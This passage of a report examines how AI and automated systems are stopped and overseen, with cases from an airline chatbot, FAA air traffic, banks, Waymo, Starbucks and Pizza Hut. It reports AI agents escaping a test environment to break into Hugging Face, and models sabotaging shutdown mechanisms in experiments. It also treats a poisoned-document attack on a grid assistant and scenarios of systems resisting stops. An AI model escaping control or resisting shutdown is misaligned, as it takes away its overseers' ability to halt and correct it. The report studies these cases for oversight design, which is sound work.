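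Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

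The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The tribunal also had limited evidence. It decided the case from written submissions, and Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on or explain what kind of chatbot it used. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. A commentary on Barry Sookman's blog, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

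The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot worked, so it would apply equally to a language model. It makes the deployer responsible to the customer, but does not settle whether a supplier would have to reimburse the deployer, or who inside the airline should have checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's policy. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" only after Moffatt sent a screenshot, almost three months after the conversation. The tribunal had no reason to find out how many other customers had received the same advice.

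### What a stop has to do

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that lawmakers concentrate on the stop button and neglect the rules and people needed to use it. Perez asks what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. Knight had not settled most of these questions. Its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router, and nobody had decided that an unusual e-mail about it should count as evidence of a problem.

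Answering those questions prepares an organisation to stop a system. To stop it, people or machines then have to detect the problem, decide to stop, reach the control, halt actions already under way, restore a consistent state and hand over to the fallback.

Detecting a failure requires a signal and someone who interprets it correctly. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff saw high-pressure alarms and blamed a familiar build-up of water in the pipes. A toxic chemical was causing the pressure, and its release killed four workers. The first people to notice a failure may also work for another organisation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four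 days later.

People can see a danger, have the authority to act and still do nothing. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. A written threshold is therefore not enough, and aviation has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. In other cases, the person who sees the danger lacks the authority to act. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

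European law leaves much of this decision to deployers. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

A control is useless if the person who needs it cannot operate it, or if nobody responds when they do. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, but they saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An AI agent's control also has to check who is using it. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

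An agent should not be able to disable its own shutdown control. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in their standing instructions, which rank above the user's messages. Perez cautions that these situations were artificial. In a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%. A language model can act only through ordinary software that holds its logins and connections, so an operator can stop it by revoking those, whatever the model produces.

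Perez compares stopping AI agents with stopping three older kinds of machine. An escalator can usually stop at once, and anyone nearby can press the button. A chemical plant has to shut down in a particular order, because cutting the power suddenly may release the heat and pressure that the process was containing. A railway needs coordination, since stopping one train affects those behind it. An AI agent can present these difficulties together. Its orders may already be in a wholesaler's system, its scheduled tasks may be running on someone else's computers, and interrupting a task halfway may do more damage than letting it finish.

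The first four steps together must take less time than the damage does. In Tempe, the software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. An AI agent may finish deleting a database before anyone can interrupt it, in which case only fixed limits can prevent the damage.

After stopping an AI agent, someone has to find any changes it left half-finished and either complete or reverse them. For example, an agent moving stock between two warehouses' records might have subtracted 500 units from the first but not yet added them to the second. The company still owns the goods, but its records show 500 too few, and the ordering software may buy replacements. Knight's rollback shows the danger of returning to an earlier version without checking whether it is safe with current orders.

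A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurized. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing unattended trains.

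Staff who take over from an AI system need to know what it has finished, what it has left undone and what they may now decide themselves. Staff are probably quicker to stop a system if they trust the fallback, because a false alarm then means an hour of slower work instead of a halt to the whole operation.

Someone also has to decide when to restart. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before investigators had established the causes. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. Perez treats this process as a model: investigation, repair, proof that the repair works, and a conditional return to service. A deployer could similarly require a faulty AI system to pass its acceptance tests again before restarting it.

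### Six scenarios, five of them hypothetical

Perez uses six scenarios to show how stopping can fail. Only the last comes from real operations, and it concerns pilots rather than AI.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquidated portfolio | An AI agent sells investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow and costly. | Hypothetical |
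| Kitchen fire | An AI agent lets a connected oven overheat. The only person present is a child with no account, and the oven has no manual stop. | Hypothetical |
| Desalination plant | An AI agent diverts electricity from plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restore the supply for days. | Hypothetical |
| Dual-use catastrophe | An AI system gets around a safeguard and causes catastrophic harm. Evidence of the danger is scarce, and the system may resist being stopped. | Hypothetical |
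| Drifting assistant | An AI assistant strays from its task through small, reasonable steps, none of which justifies a stop. | Hypothetical, drawing on experiments |
| Unstable approach | A pilot continues an unsafe landing although the rules require another attempt. | Documented in aviation |

The desalination scenario has a partial precedent. In September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. No AI agent caused it, but it shows how a country can lose much of its water supply at once, which stopping an agent would not fix. Of the five scenarios, the drifting assistant is the closest to ordinary business use. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average three to four steps before they happened, but this does not establish how well such a monitor would work in a company's own systems.

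Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system by having two language models from rival companies classify about 1,400 cases in the AI Incident Database, with fixed instructions and a procedure for resolving disagreements. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nothing had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly clear legal authority to intervene in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, and mostly the technical means in cases involving vehicles and robots.

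The first result is more reliable than the second. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. The 80% of incidents without a stop include many that have little in common with Knight's. A deepfake, for example, may do its harm after the software that made it has finished running. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents, so it will miss many systems that staff stopped before any harm occurred.

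## Case reports from infrastructure: air traffic, banks and driverless cars

Official inquiries can take months or years. Until they report, outsiders have to rely on company statements, officials' remarks and press coverage. Much of this dates from the first few days, before anyone has examined the equipment properly, so it can be wrong about which system failed.

### An AI launch three days before a ground stop

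On 10 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to all 22 of the country's en-route centres, which control aircraft between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Three days later, the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Silverman (2026), in *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing*, calls it the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. Because the halt came so soon after the expansion, SMART was an obvious possible cause.

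SMART predicts where too many aircraft will need the same airspace or runway, and recommends routes and departure times to avoid the conflict. It uses airline schedules, weather forecasts, airport capacity and other data. The FAA's one-page description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" alongside existing systems and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. The supplier, a start-up called Air Space Intelligence, won a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million in June 2026 for SMART and the traffic-management platform that contains it, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

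Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* gives the FAA's account of how people review SMART's recommendations. Specialists in Washington validate the data, the recommendations pass through the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, and the leaders of local facilities approve or reject them. This is what Sharma and Pursiainen call a human in the loop. A bad forecast could still do harm if everyone accepted it and approved a bad plan, for example one that sent too many flights towards a gap between storms that then closed.

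The ground stop had a different kind of cause. Radar data and communication with aircraft had become unreliable. On the evening of 13 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had contributed. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports Duffy's reason, that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the software that controllers use to track aircraft. The supplier also denied any involvement, according to the Associated Press's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

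Duffy and the supplier both had an interest in clearing SMART. The later account from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, is more persuasive because the company faced most of the blame and would have benefited from another explanation. Its own investigation still pointed to routers, the devices that direct data through a network.

### How a router flooded the network

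L3Harris was replacing the FAA's old copper lines with optical fibre and installing new routers made by Juniper. On 21 October, a technician tried and failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and he returned on 13 November. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician did not know the fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician eventually forced the installation through, according to Bedford's account in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop*. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which then spread across the network.

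The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment and made data unstable at 17 of the 22 centres, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers landed them safely using the radar and radio links that still worked. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Texas, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Counts of cancelled flights range from about 9,100 to 12,500, and the ground stop did not cause all of them.

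The first official explanation was also misleading. On the night of the outage, Duffy blamed old equipment and said recently installed digital equipment had kept working. A day later, he connected the failure to the modernisation work, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. Old equipment had failed, but the new router had started the flood.

The companies still disagree about why the router behaved as it did. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a post-mortem by Cisco, which made the older routers. Cisco concluded that the two types can work together, but that L3Harris had put Juniper routers with a certain broadcasting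 feature in the wrong parts of the network. It also found that L3Harris was slow to detect the problem, which prolonged the disruption. Juniper's owner says its product performed as L3Harris had configured it.

Bedford's explanation comes from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating in early December. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and accused the company of withholding its logs, which it denies. SMART has no role in any of these competing accounts.

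The outage did not involve AI, but it raises familiar questions about testing and fallback. The FAA says it tested the router for a year before installations began, and 68 earlier installations had worked. According to Silverman, thirteen Democratic senators accepted that a sample had passed pre-deployment tests but asked whether those tests reflected real operating conditions. Before the FAA resumed installations, they wanted it to prove that the network could switch to a backup and that technicians could undo an installation. Only a check at the site, not a laboratory test of the router, would have found the faulty line in Arkansas.

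The failed attempt in October now looks like a warning that someone should have investigated before the technician tried again. That judgement relies on hindsight, because the public accounts do not give the number of other installations that failed at first and then succeeded without trouble. The case for better monitoring is stronger, because slow detection was part of the problem and the FAA had seen a monitoring failure seventeen years earlier. After a router upgrade disrupted air traffic in 2009, the agency found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed. CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper* reports that Duffy admitted the FAA should have supervised its contractor better and promised the agency its own tools for monitoring the network.

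### What lawmakers asked about SMART

Weeks before the outage, lawmakers and the controllers' union questioned whether the FAA had prepared properly for SMART's launch. Clearing SMART of causing the ground stop does not settle that question.

SMART began limited operation around Washington on 21 September. The next day, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, and so could not judge how it would affect controllers. As Nelson points out, others may have tested the tool.

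A group of House Democrats wrote to Duffy and Bedford on 9 October, asking them to pause SMART. The letter, published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), says that, according to several sources, front-line staff learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. The lawmakers asked who approved the launch, how the FAA had tested the AI in severe weather and during outages, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after their local managers had accepted it. The letter also cites a federal policy that treats AI in traffic control as "high-impact". The policy requires high-impact AI to have testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and adequate operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the department had put SMART in that category.

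Twenty-three House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, on 13 October to examine SMART and its parent platform. They wrote that front-line staff "apparently had little to no input" into its development and had received limited training, MeriTalk reports. They also questioned why the FAA had started in the crowded airspace around Washington instead of somewhere simpler, and worried that the AI might invent safety-critical information. That last risk applies mainly to language models, and the letter of 9 October includes a question about which models SMART uses.

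These lawmakers belong to the opposition party and rely partly on unnamed sources. But the FAA could answer most of their questions by producing documents, such as a signed risk assessment or a training record.

The lawmakers who wrote the 9 October letter understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. Counting from 21 September, the evaluation would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART on 10 November, after 50 days. If the lawmakers had understood the plan correctly, the FAA decided to expand SMART without the full results.

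AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* cites the FAA's count of 180 flights that took new routes with SMART's help by 10 November. The new routes saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours of flying time in total. The figures do not show how much of this the specialists would have saved without SMART, how often they rejected its recommendations, or whether any accepted recommendation made matters worse. There were fewer than four reroutes a day, so reviewers probably had time to check each one properly. Nationwide use may bring many more, and approval is a weaker safeguard when reviewers have only a minute or so for each decision.

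On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote again. They said they had received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it, and called SMART a "largely untested system", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They asked which data the FAA had used for validation and what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, and cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. The lawmakers' October letter had set no deadline for the GAO's audit, and in late November AVweb still described the audit only as a request.

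### Security patches that broke banks' systems

In the week after the ground stop, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages. So did an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information. This time, officials did see an indirect connection with AI.

AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software. Once an organisation learns of a flaw, it has to install a patch (a software change that removes the flaw) before an attacker exploits it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI had helped to find. It also cites another press report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing.

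The AI tools that found the flaws may have worked as intended, but the trouble came when staff had to change live systems faster than they could test the changes. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can use the known flaws before they are patched.

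When AI tools produce more patches than a bank can test, outages can rise much faster than the number of patches. Suppose a bank can test 50 patches a week and receives 40. One patch in 200 would cause an outage, and testing catches nine out of ten of those, so the bank can expect about one outage a year. If AI tools raise the number of patches to 200 a week and the bank installs 150 of them untested, it can expect about 40 outages a year, even though the patches are no worse than before. The number of patches rises fivefold, but outages rise about 39-fold because nearly all of the additional patches skip testing.

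The bank could instead refuse to install anything untested. The queue would then grow by 150 patches a week. After a month, 600 known flaws would remain unfixed, and testing the patches for them would take twelve weeks. Attackers with similar AI tools could find some of these flaws before the bank fixed them. Hiring people to install patches would not solve this unless the bank also added people and equipment to test them.

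Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, calls the outages "a failure of implementation". He told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees the recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Steinhauer disagrees with that label and regards the disruption as a phase that organisations have to go through. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. He compares the disruption to a transport department closing a cracked bridge for repairs because a collapse would be worse.

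Steinhauer's comparison overlooks that a transport department can usually announce a closure, choose a quiet time and send traffic another way, whereas the banks' customers had no warning. Patching quickly may have been necessary, but some of the outages may still have been avoidable. A bank can install an urgent patch on a few machines first and, unlike Knight Capital, watch them handle real transactions before going further. It can also keep the old version ready in case it has to go back. It would be useful to compare banks that rolled out similar numbers of patches in different ways, but neither man does.

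The forecast that patching will decline is also uncertain. It assumes that organisations remove old flaws faster than new software adds more. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Deutscher (2026) quotes Prince Kohli, head of a software testing company, as saying that AI is speeding up both software development and the discovery of flaws. If so, the peak in patching could last a long time. Kohli sells testing and Shah sells AI systems, so both have a commercial interest in how companies understand the problem.

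The evidence that patches caused the outages is second-hand and does not identify which patch broke which system. Deutscher notes that the NSA's outage had no officially stated cause. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, went further than Warner's spokesperson and attributed the month's wave of outages more generally to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. That explanation does not fit the ground stop, which followed the installation of a router. Microsoft traced a day-long failure of its e-mail service to two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. The Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times describes the outages as unrelated, though several failures in one week can easily look like a single event caused by AI-driven patching.

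### Driverless cars when the traffic lights went out

In the bank outages, work arrived faster than people could check it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar problem with its remote staff during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at or near the affected junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

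Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, a car also sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that it has interpreted the situation correctly, and waits for the answer. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long and added to the congestion.

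The fallback failed because one event caused all the requests. If cars encounter odd situations independently, a small team can serve a large fleet, since few cars will need help at the same moment. Suppose ten remote employees can together answer 20 requests a minute, and five arrive in a normal minute. If a power cut raises that to 50, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. With twice the staff, the queue would still grow by ten cars a minute.

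A test with one car, or even 20, would not have revealed this problem, because each car would reach a dark junction, ask for confirmation, receive it within seconds and drive on. To find the problem before launch, a deployer has to simulate an event that affects most of the fleet and count how many requests arrive together. Adding cars was enough to make Waymo's fallback inadequate, without any change to the software, so a deployer also has to repeat the test as the fleet grows. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its present scale.

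Stopping is also a poor fallback for a car in the middle of a junction. One stopped car is a nuisance, but dozens can block buses and fire engines. A car that cannot get an answer therefore needs somewhere to go, such as the nearest kerb, and the operator needs a rule for when to stop sending cars into an area without power.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks. A few mistakes will now go uncorrected if remote staff had been catching real ones, but little is lost if they had almost always confirmed what the car already intended to do. Waymo can check its records of past requests to see how often staff corrected the cars. The figure of 7,000 crossings does not help, because it does not include how many cars asked for help or how long they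 waited.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, said after the power cut that it was looking into what had happened. Regulators need to know whether the cars obey traffic law at a junction where the traffic lights are out, how many remote staff are on duty, how quickly those staff answer when the whole fleet needs them, and who can move a stranded car if nobody answers.

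### Power, water, rail and telecoms

An AI system that only advises an operator could still contribute to a serious failure. *SoK*, a review of security research by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes an electricity company whose staff use an AI assistant to help diagnose faults and plan maintenance. An attacker alters one of the documents the assistant consults. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks consistent with procedure but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, which strains neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software then reuses the same false information, which makes recovery harder.

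Thapa and colleagues use this hypothetical example to show why a label such as "data poisoning" explains only part of what goes wrong. They sort risks by five mechanisms: what AI newly lets attackers and defenders do, how attackers get in, how a failure spreads, how people lose effective control, and whether the organisation can respond. In the grid example, checking where documents come from could keep the false instruction out. If that failed, limits on switching could prevent the worst actions, and a rehearsed fallback could shorten the recovery.

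The review also explains why infrastructure operators find it hard to test such protections. Researchers often assume they can examine a model's inner workings and test it offline, but operators have to keep the service running, depend on equipment of many different ages, and may have only short periods for testing. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the operator limits what the AI system can reach and change, requires human approval for some actions, and keeps a way to undo them.

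Their review describes recurring mechanisms, not every threat, so it cannot show how often AI systems fail in power, water, rail or telecoms. Other work on these sectors also relies on invented cases, including the generator model in guidance from CISA and its partners, and the diverted electricity in Perez's desalination scenario. These cases help operators decide what to test, but they are not evidence that such failures are common.

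The use of invented cases does not show that real failures are rare. A water company that switches off a poor forecasting model has little reason to announce it, and outsiders would notice only if customers lost their supply. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but their reports to regulators may never become public.

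## Case reports from supply chains: stock counting and delivery scheduling

A failed AI system is harder to hide in shops and restaurants than at a water company, because thousands of employees and customers see the empty shelves and late deliveries. In May 2026, Starbucks withdrew an AI stock-counting tool from its North American stores after less than nine months, and both its staff and its supplier talked to reporters. In the same month, a company that runs Pizza Hut restaurants sued the chain over an AI system for managing kitchens and deliveries. That company's account comes from its legal complaint, which is written to persuade a court.

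### Counting milk with a tablet

Four Starbucks chief executives in five years have blamed lost sales on stores running out of basics such as milk and cup lids, Cunningham reports in *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a January 2026 Reuters investigation. Starbucks launched a tool called Automated Counting in September 2025 to improve its records of what each store had. An employee held a tablet up to a shelf, and the software recognised and counted each product using camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It displayed the results over the image for the employee to check, then sent them to Starbucks' inventory system. The tool covered milk, syrups and other drink ingredients, and staff still counted other stock by hand.

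NomadGo, a start-up of about 30 people near Seattle, supplied the tool. It was meant to cut an hour's counting to between 10 and 12 minutes, GeekWire reports. Starbucks said that stores with the tool counted their stock eight times as often as before, according to Restaurant Dive. If both figures refer to the same stock, eight scans would take 80 to 96 minutes, compared with an hour for the single hand count they replaced. In that case, even a tool that made no errors would have given Starbucks more up-to-date records but taken more of its employees' time.

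Ten café workers and managers told Cunningham that the tool often miscounted products, confused similar types of milk or missed items. Fast Company later interviewed dozens of employees, and GeekWire's summary of that investigation describes refrigerator reflections that doubled the milk count and stores with poor Wi-Fi that lost their progress halfway through a scan. NomadGo had said at launch that its software ran on the tablet and stayed responsive without a network connection. Both accounts could be true if the tablet could recognise a carton offline but needed a connection to save the count in Starbucks' systems.

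A few dozen employees are a small sample from 11,300 stores, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. But the employees describe similar errors, and Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months* points out an example in Starbucks' own launch video, where the tool misses a bottle of peppermint syrup.

### What 99% accuracy leaves out

NomadGo advertised 99% accuracy, and GeekWire reports that its software achieved this in controlled tests. The launch announcement does not define an error, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If a store stocks 100 products and the tool counts each one correctly 99% of the time, a scan will contain one wrong count on average. If the errors are independent, about 63% of scans will contain at least one. The employee doesn't know which product is wrong, so they have to check all 100 to find the error.

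Checking an AI tool's stock counts can take as much time as the tool saves. *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug* (Stone, 2026) describes a barista who notices that the tool has confused two milks, corrects the count and then checks everything else because the first result was wrong. The store has then done both a scan and a hand count. Stone therefore argues that errors have to be rare and easy to spot and correct.

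The errors at Starbucks were probably also correlated across stores. NomadGo's chief executive, David Greschler, said the software could need up to six weeks of retraining for seasonal cups or limited-time packaging, and his developers sometimes learned of new packaging only once it was in stores. If a holiday carton is on sale for eight weeks and retraining starts on the first day, the tool may recognise it reliably for only the last two. Until then, many stores may miscount the same product in the same way, so the errors don't cancel out when Starbucks adds up how much its stores need.

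Carl Addison, a Starbucks shift supervisor in Washington state, said the tool "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). This is one person's impression, but it is what one would expect if packaging changed faster than NomadGo could retrain the software. In that case, Starbucks, the deployer, would have caused the drift. Controls on changes after launch usually focus on the supplier's updates, but here the supplier needed notice from the deployer. Starbucks could have sent NomadGo samples of each new package six weeks before it reached the stores.

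Stone says that Starbucks tried the tool for years before the North American rollout. The public accounts do not include the trial results or the error rate that Starbucks was prepared to accept. A trial that lasted through a holiday season, with new packaging arriving unannounced, would have had a good chance of exposing the retraining problem. Starbucks's trial may have exposed it, and the company may have decided that the benefits were worth the errors.

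Former employees told Cunningham that Starbucks could not automate store counts with cameras, as it does in China, because its American suppliers' packaging varied so much. In 2023, executives counted 1,500 combinations of cups and lids. The clothing chain Zara instead attached radio tags to its goods, which identify items regardless of their appearance. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Rogelberg that Zara's example mainly shows a company adapting a technology to its own needs over many years.

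### From a wrong count to an empty shelf

A store that wants to have 40 cartons of oat milk after each delivery orders 40 minus the number it has left. If 12 cartons are in the refrigerator, it should order 28. If a reflection makes the tool count 24, the store orders 16 and has only 28 after the delivery. It will run out if customers use 35 cartons before the next delivery. If the tool doubles the count every time, the store stops ordering once it has 20 cartons, because the tool counts them as 40. If the tool misses the 12 cartons, the store orders 40 and ends up with 52, some of which may spoil.

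Addison described the first kind of error, in which an inflated count led to a delivery that was too small. It is less clear how directly the counts determined orders across the company. At launch, Starbucks' technology chief said the tool might soon make automatic restocking possible, and the company later told Reuters that it had returned "ownership of inventory to coffeehouse teams". A manager who places the order can correct an absurd count only if they know roughly what is in the refrigerator, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

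Shortages also had causes that more accurate counting could not fix. According to two former employees, less than a third of truck deliveries to Starbucks' distribution centres in early 2024 were complete and unloaded on time. The usual goal is at least 95%. The company also processed store inventories and resupply orders on a computer system whose basic design dated from the 1990s. Starbucks said the tool had improved product availability but did not say by how much. There is good evidence that the tool miscounted, but it does not establish that the tool made shortages worse overall.

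An earlier Starbucks system used machine learning to predict each store's sales and recommend orders. Employees told Cunningham that it tended to recommend too little. Shortly before its autumn promotion in September 2025, the company scaled the system back and gave store managers more control. Stores across the country then received too many bacon sandwiches and apple croissants. One barista in Connecticut threw away three garbage bags of food in a night, the most he had seen in 13 years. The Food Bank for New York City confirmed that donations from Starbucks had risen.

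So returning a decision to people can also go wrong. Bainbridge's theory suggests that managers may have been out of practice at ordering, but seasonal products are hard for anyone to predict, and Cunningham's report does not establish who chose the quantities. Starbucks also changed how stores ordered at about the same time as it changed how they counted, so even Starbucks would find it hard to tell which change had caused a particular shortage or surplus.

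### How Starbucks ended it

Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April 2026 that it was ending the programme. It told its baristas on 18 May, instructing them to remove the tool's QR codes from the shelves and count by hand. In May, the company said it had moved to "a single, consistent process across all inventory counts", Supply Chain Dive reports, but it did not confirm that errors were the reason. It came closer to confirming this in July, when it told GeekWire that "when it fell short, we listened to feedback and changed course".

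NomadGo gave a different explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, quotes Greschler as calling the decision a complete surprise and saying that "there's nothing you can do when leadership and strategy change". Each company has an interest in its own version, since NomadGo needs other customers to believe its software works and Starbucks would like to be known for listening to its staff. Both versions could be true, because new leaders might be less willing to tolerate errors that their predecessors had accepted. If the two companies had agreed on a maximum error rate and reviewed the results every month, NomadGo would probably have seen the decision coming.

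The employees' complaints reached someone who could act on them. Starbucks shared staff comments with the press, including one from an employee who was "very grateful our thoughts about AI count were heard". The company chose which comments to share, but those comments fit what employees had told reporters months earlier.

Counting by hand still worked as a fallback because staff had never stopped doing it for other products, so they only had to add milk and drink ingredients. Starbucks could also take weeks to withdraw the counting tool, whereas Knight Capital's staff had to stop a fault that was losing millions of dollars a minute.

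Within days of hearing the news, NomadGo laid off much of its workforce, including the technical team that managed the Starbucks integration. Any store that kept scanning until 18 May was then using a tool without its main support team. A deployer can avoid this by paying the supplier to keep that team until the last site has switched over.

A smaller rollout would have limited the damage. Stone mentions that McDonald's ended a test of automated drive-through ordering in 2024 after trying it in more than 100 restaurants, and is now testing a new system in five. During September 2025, Starbucks expanded its tool from "thousands" of stores to all 11,300, just before the season when it changes much of its packaging. It could have kept the tool in a few hundred stores until January and expanded only if the counts stayed accurate over the holidays.

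### The step that Dragontail removed

In 2024, Pizza Hut began moving its stores onto Dragontail, an AI system that manages food preparation and delivery, PMQ reports. Chaac Pizza Northeast runs 111 Pizza Hut restaurants in the north-eastern United States as a franchisee and has to follow Pizza Hut's rules. It sued Pizza Hut in the Business Court of Texas on 6 May 2026, claiming that the system had cost it more than $100 million in business and enterprise value, according to PPC Land. Pizza Hut told Restaurant Dive that it was reviewing the claim and would respond "through the appropriate legal channels". The account that follows is Chaac's allegation and has not been established as fact.

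Chaac employs no delivery drivers and relies on DoorDash, whose drivers can decline a job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pizza Hut's AI delivery system cooks up $100 million franchisee lawsuit*, the restaurant's manager used to mark each order as ready by hand on a separate tablet. Drivers learned only that there was an order to collect, and the manager could block drivers with poor ratings.

Dragontail sent information from the kitchen to DoorDash automatically, which made the tablet unnecessary. Chaac says drivers could then see each order's progress and tip, whether the customer was paying in cash, and which other orders were coming up at the same restaurant. Drivers allegedly held finished pizzas for up to 15 minutes while waiting for others to come out of the oven, and often refused orders with low tips.

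Chaac says that 90% of its deliveries took 30 minutes or less before the change, and that half took 45 minutes or more afterwards. If those figures are right, the share taking 45 minutes or more rose at least fivefold, because no more than 10% of deliveries can have taken that long before the change. Chaac also says that sales in New York went from growing by more than 10% to falling by 9.78%.

The sales figures are weaker evidence than the delivery times. Pizza Hut's parent company announced in February 2026 that it would close 250 of the chain's restaurants, which suggests that the brand had wider problems. If Chaac's restaurants switched to Dragontail on different dates, a court could check whether deliveries slowed at each one soon after it switched. It could also check whether deliveries slowed at franchisees that use Dragontail but employ their own drivers. If they did not, Chaac's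 explanation would be much more convincing.

### Why a driver would wait

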